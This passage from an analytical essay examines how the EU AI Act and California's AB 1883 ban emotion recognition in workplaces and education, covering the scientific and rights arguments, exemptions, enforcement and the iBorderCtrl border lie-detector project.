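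Some companies draw the line in much the same place. Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023) reports that UX Mining, a Polish start-up, analyses volunteers as they try out products, an application its co-founder said it chose because "consent is quite clear". Beyond Emotion, a German firm whose picture frame tracks the moods of elderly people, turned down a call centre that wanted to monitor its employees' concentration. Both firms welcomed the limits the European Parliament was proposing. Their customers may not always be as free to refuse as the firms suggest (an elderly person may accept the picture frame to please her children), but they are freer than employees. The case against milder remedies is therefore strong for schools and workplaces and much weaker for product trials, which campaigners for a ban in all contexts would also stop.

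### Medical, safety and disability uses

A complete ban would also stop uses that most people would welcome. *Nothing to Be Happy about* lists devices that help autistic people in daily life and cars that respond when a driver is tired or aggressive. Castro adds that the technology could help blind people and the estimated 10% of the population who have difficulty identifying emotions. That is the usual estimate for alexithymia, which is mainly difficulty recognising one's own feelings, so software that reads other people's faces would help a smaller share of people.

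Even a partial ban can discourage lawful products. MorphCast, an Italian company, makes software that adapts videos to viewers' reactions. Its founder, Stefano Bargagni, told Science|Business in June 2023 that the company faced "the threat of extinction". Major clients had halted projects because they feared the coming law, and investors were hard to find, although the Parliament's proposed ban did not cover entertainment or advertising. Bargagni said he supported regulation but wanted the EU to agree on it with other major countries first.

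The scientific objection does not apply equally to all of these uses. Tiredness is a bodily state, and engineers can test a warning system by checking whether the driver's eyes close or the car drifts out of its lane. A system that infers sadness from a patient's face is harder to defend, because a face is no better evidence of feeling in a clinic than in an office. Kupiec doubts that emotion inference could meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement even for medical or safety purposes. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, criticises the AI Act for citing serious concerns about the science but banning the technology only in narrow circumstances. Anyone who relies on the pseudoscience argument alone should agree with Caso. The rights argument makes exceptions easier to justify, since a patient can consent to an examination and benefit from it.

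The campaigners' own 2022 amendment would have exempted technologies that assist disabled people. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the claim that emotion recognition can never work. A blind person who relies on a false reading may be less able to correct it than a sighted person. Access Now had itself opposed using the technology on patients.

Campaigners could make the exemption consistent in two ways. They could exempt only aids that report visible expressions, telling a blind user that the person opposite is smiling, as a sighted friend might. The objection to the science would not apply to these aids, because they make no claim about what the person feels. Alternatively, campaigners could accept that an aid infers emotions badly and allow it because the user chooses it, can switch it off and has no power over the person in front of the camera. But that person has not consented.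 If inferring someone's emotions is wrong in itself, the aid wrongs her too. The exemption makes more sense if the wrong is what powerful institutions do with the inferences, and in that case a ban should target those institutions.

Microsoft made the same exception. In June 2022 it stopped offering emotion inference to new customers of its Face API, one of the services Rhue had tested, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. But it kept the capability for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Its reasons for the withdrawal resembled the campaigners': privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotions, and the inability to generalise the link between expressions and feelings across uses, regions and groups of people. It also feared that customers would use the feature to stereotype people or deny them services. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about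 Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the withdrawal covered only the Azure Face services. For its other products, Microsoft said only that such systems needed careful analysis.

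## How the argument shaped the EU AI Act, and what the law bans

### From disclosure to a ban

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required only disclosure for most uses of emotion recognition. Police and migration authorities that used emotion recognition or polygraphs would have faced the stricter duties for high-risk systems.

Two months later, the EU's data protection bodies objected in a joint opinion, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* quotes. They called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended banning it, with exceptions for health and research. They also wanted to prohibit AI systems of unproven scientific validity, and gave the polygraph as an example.

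In April 2022 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published a draft report that added a ban on predictive policing but none on emotion recognition. The campaigners' amendment followed in May. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position that would have banned AI systems from inferring emotions in four areas: law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The campaigners had asked for a comprehensive ban, and under this one shops and advertisers could still have used the technology, but it covered the institutions that can do the most harm to people they misjudge.

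Parliament then had to agree a text with the national governments, whose December 2022 position contained no such ban. Their December 2023 deal kept the ban for workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, but dropped it for police and borders. The negotiators met in private, so there is little public record of who conceded what. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists who obtained internal documents, reported in January 2025 that France had led the governments pressing for wide freedom for police and security services, which fits the outcome. The evidence about faces had not changed between June and December, and it counted against emotion recognition at borders as much as in workplaces.

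### Two reasons in one recital

The Act explains the ban in Recital 44. A recital is an introductory paragraph that gives the reasons for a rule and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duties. Recital 44 expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition and names three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The review by Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings in the same order.

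Parliament's version of June 2023 was even closer to the review's wording, because it explained each term in brackets. To explain limited reliability, both texts say that emotions are "neither reliably expressed through" a common set of movements, and to explain limited generalisability, both refer to "the effects of context and culture". Recitals do not cite their sources, so the borrowing is undocumented, but the match is probably not a coincidence. The drafters also went beyond the review's findings, which were about faces. Parliament applied them to pulse and voice as well, and the final recital applies them to every system that infers emotions.

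Parliament based the whole ban on this scientific ground, arguing in its recital that unreliable systems were especially open to abuse in the four areas it wanted to cover. The final recital keeps the scientific argument but adds that the imbalance of power at work and in education, combined with the intrusiveness of the systems, could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. The law needed some such reason for banning emotion recognition only in these two settings, because if the technology does not work, it fails in every other setting too.

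The added ground, the imbalance of power, explains why the ban covers employees and pupils but not shoppers, who can leave. It doesn't explain why the ban leaves out the police. A traveller at a border post or a suspect in an interview room has less power than almost any employee, and can't get out of the situation by resigning. Recital 44 therefore contains two arguments that would each support a ban on police use, but the Act has no such ban.

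### What Article 5(1)(f) covers

The prohibition, in Article 5(1)(f), applies to companies that sell AI systems for inferring people's emotions at work or in education, and to the employers and schools that use them. It took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which interpret each part of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*.

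Recital 18 gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown, a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. Canon's smile-operated doors might therefore be lawful in a European office. The guidelines treat an "attitude" as an emotion so that vendors can't avoid the law by using a different word.

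It is less clear whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions. The Act's general definition of an emotion recognition system includes them, but Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that watches video calls for signs that an employee means to resign. Read literally, the ban does not cover it. Yet one of the Commission's own examples is a system that infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent, which combines an emotion with a prediction. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too.

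**Biometric data.** The ban covers only inferences drawn from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It does not cover software that infers an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. The final Act partly addressed Access Now's worry about heart rates, because its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data allow unique identification. Under Recital 14, however, the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court decided that this brought in the identification requirement, many emotion recognition systems would fall outside the ban. The guidelines reject this reading, but the Future of Privacy Forum thinks they give Recital 14 too little attention.

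**Workplace and education.** The guidelines interpret both broadly. A workplace can be a shop, a car or a video call, and the ban applies from recruitment to dismissal, as Wolters Kluwer notes. Education includes admissions and has no age limit. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* and HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* report many of the Commission's examples:

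| Use | Status under Article 5(1)(f) | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam or voice | Banned | They are at work |
| The call centre tracks its customers' anger | Not banned | Customers are not employees, but the system must not track staff too |
| A supermarket's cameras track whether staff are happy | Banned | They are at work |
| Software monitors the emotional tone of a team's video calls | Banned | A virtual workplace counts |
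| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment or probation | Banned | Employment includes both |
| A university uses it in tests for new students | Banned | Education includes admissions |
| An employee uses it for personal training | Not banned | The results must not reach those responsible for HR |
| An airline detects that a pilot is tired | Not banned | Fatigue is not an emotion |
| Software infers emotions from written text | Not banned | Text is not biometric data |

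The limits of the ban follow the recital's concern with power rather than its doubts about the science. Call-centre software can analyse both sides of a conversation, and it is no better at recognising anger in a customer than in an employee, but the law forbids only inferring the employee's emotions. The allowance for training reflects the same concern, because a misreading cannot affect an employee's promotion if the result is used only in her training.

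They may also be hard to follow in practice. Under the guidelines, systems aimed at customers should have safeguards, and employers must not track staff, but a microphone that picks up the customer will often pick up the employee too. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers products that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that also reports the mood.

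The guidelines keep the exceptions for medical and safety reasons narrow. A therapeutic system must be a medical device with the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU product rules. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor stress or burnout, even with good intentions. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a shop can't use it to catch dishonest cashiers by looking for nervous faces. Under both exceptions, there must be an explicit need, the use must be limited in time and scale, and nobody may reuse the data for another purpose. None of these conditions requires evidence that the system identifies emotions correctly. The CE mark brings in some testing for medical devices, but none of the conditions for safety uses addresses the scientific concerns in Recital 44.

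### Police, borders and everyone else

Outside workplaces and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. This includes its use in police interviews, border checks, shops, billboards and games.

The EU has itself paid for research into such a system. iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of EU money, developed a lie detector for travellers and tested it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A computer-generated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly reveal lying. When a reporter from The Intercept tried it in 2019 and answered truthfully, it marked some of the answers as lies. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament who regards the technology as pseudoscience, sued to see the project's documents, including its ethical assessments. The EU's courts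 gave him access to some of them but let the funding agency withhold others to protect the developers' commercial interests.

A successor to iBorderCtrl would be lawful today if it met the high-risk requirements. The Act lists polygraphs and similar tools used by police and migration authorities as high-risk in their own right, so the system's classification wouldn't depend on whether deceit is an emotion or an intention. This is the strangest part of the law for anyone who accepts the pseudoscience argument, because risk management, documentation and human oversight can catch a fault in a system that generally works, but they can't make a facial twitch evidence of lying. A human overseer has no better way than the software to check what a stranger at the border feels.

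In March 2024 Access Now called the Act a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement, and the coalition around EDRi complained that the bans left out policing and migration. Still, in under three years the campaigners had moved the law from requiring that people be told about emotion recognition to banning it in workplaces and education.

### Fines, enforcement and delay

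An employer or vendor that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. National authorities enforce the ban. They must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

A case from before the Act gives some idea of how they may reason. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, under the GDPR. The bank had used AI to analyse the emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority ordered the bank to stop the analysis, and held that it should have weighed its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees are in a subordinate position. The authority did not class the recordings as biometric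 data under the GDPR, and it did not need to prove that the software was inaccurate. The fine covered the treatment of customers as well as staff, so in this respect the GDPR reached further than the Act's ban.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to emotion recognition from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the ban. Until December 2027, the main duty the Act places on a shop that scans its customers' moods is to tell them. Police are exempt from this duty when they use systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

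### California's ban

California has since passed its own ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on workplace technology, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026).

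The California law forbids public and private employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the nervous system. It is wider than the European ban in one respect, because it does not require biometric data and its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' communications (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). Software that infers resentment from an employee's emails, which is lawful under Article 5(1)(f), therefore seems to be illegal in California.

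It is narrower in other respects. It protects employees but not pupils, and its definition of an employee as someone whom an employer employs appears to leave out job applicants. The Senate removed independent contractors after business groups objected to including them. It also removed bans on drawing inferences from a worker's gait, inferring protected characteristics such as religion, and using facial recognition as a basis for dismissal. A separate exemption covers aircraft development and national security, military, space and defence work, where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.

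The safety clause is badly drafted. In May the bill allowed surveillance tools "to ensure safety" only if they did not use AI to infer emotions or the other protected matters. The enacted version says that the law does not prohibit a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Barnes & Thornburg read this as allowing a safety tool only if it does neither of the forbidden things. But the comma and the "or otherwise" also allow a broader reading, under which any tool that ensures safety is exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the April version, describes SmartCap, a headband that detects tiredness in miners from their brain waves. The European emotion ban would not cover it, because fatigue is not an emotion. But SmartCap collects neural data, so it would be lawful in California only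 under the broader reading.

The penalty is at most $500 for each violation, but the law does not define a violation. A call centre that monitored 200 people could owe up to $100,000 a day if a court counted each employee each day, or up to $500 in total if it counted only the installation of the software. The bill's history supports the lower count, since the March version set the penalty "per employee for each violation" and later versions dropped "per employee". The Senate also removed workers' right to sue and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional. The penalty is mild compared with the EU's 7% of turnover, though courts can also order an employer to stop.

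Californian lawmakers relied more on privacy than on science. Isaac Bryan, the bill's author, spoke of "profound risks" to privacy and of "unaccountable discrimination". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its analysis by saying that nobody should have to trade privacy for a job. It called the practices "scientifically questionable", but later described the tools' accuracy as "an open question" and added, "Regardless, the tools are increasingly common". Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, told the committee that how we feel on a given day is "literally what privacy is made of", an objection that would be stronger if the software worked.

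Doubts about accuracy were raised mainly as concerns about discrimination. In the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), a summary prepared for the floor vote in May, Bryan says that emotion recognition and facial recognition are notorious for misidentifying people of colour, and labour unions warn that the software may miss cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive". These complaints are about errors that affect some groups more than others, which a better product could in principle fix. Neither Bryan nor the unions claimed that emotions can't be inferred at all.

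Their opponents did not defend the science either. *AB 1883* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's analysis of the March version, lists uses that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted to keep: detecting shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving, theft, or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Most of these are actions that an employer can check without knowing what anyone feels. The enacted law contains no counterpart to Recital 44. Its only formal finding is that workplace surveillance is a matter of statewide concern, so a vendor that proved its software accurate would not refute any premise stated in the law.
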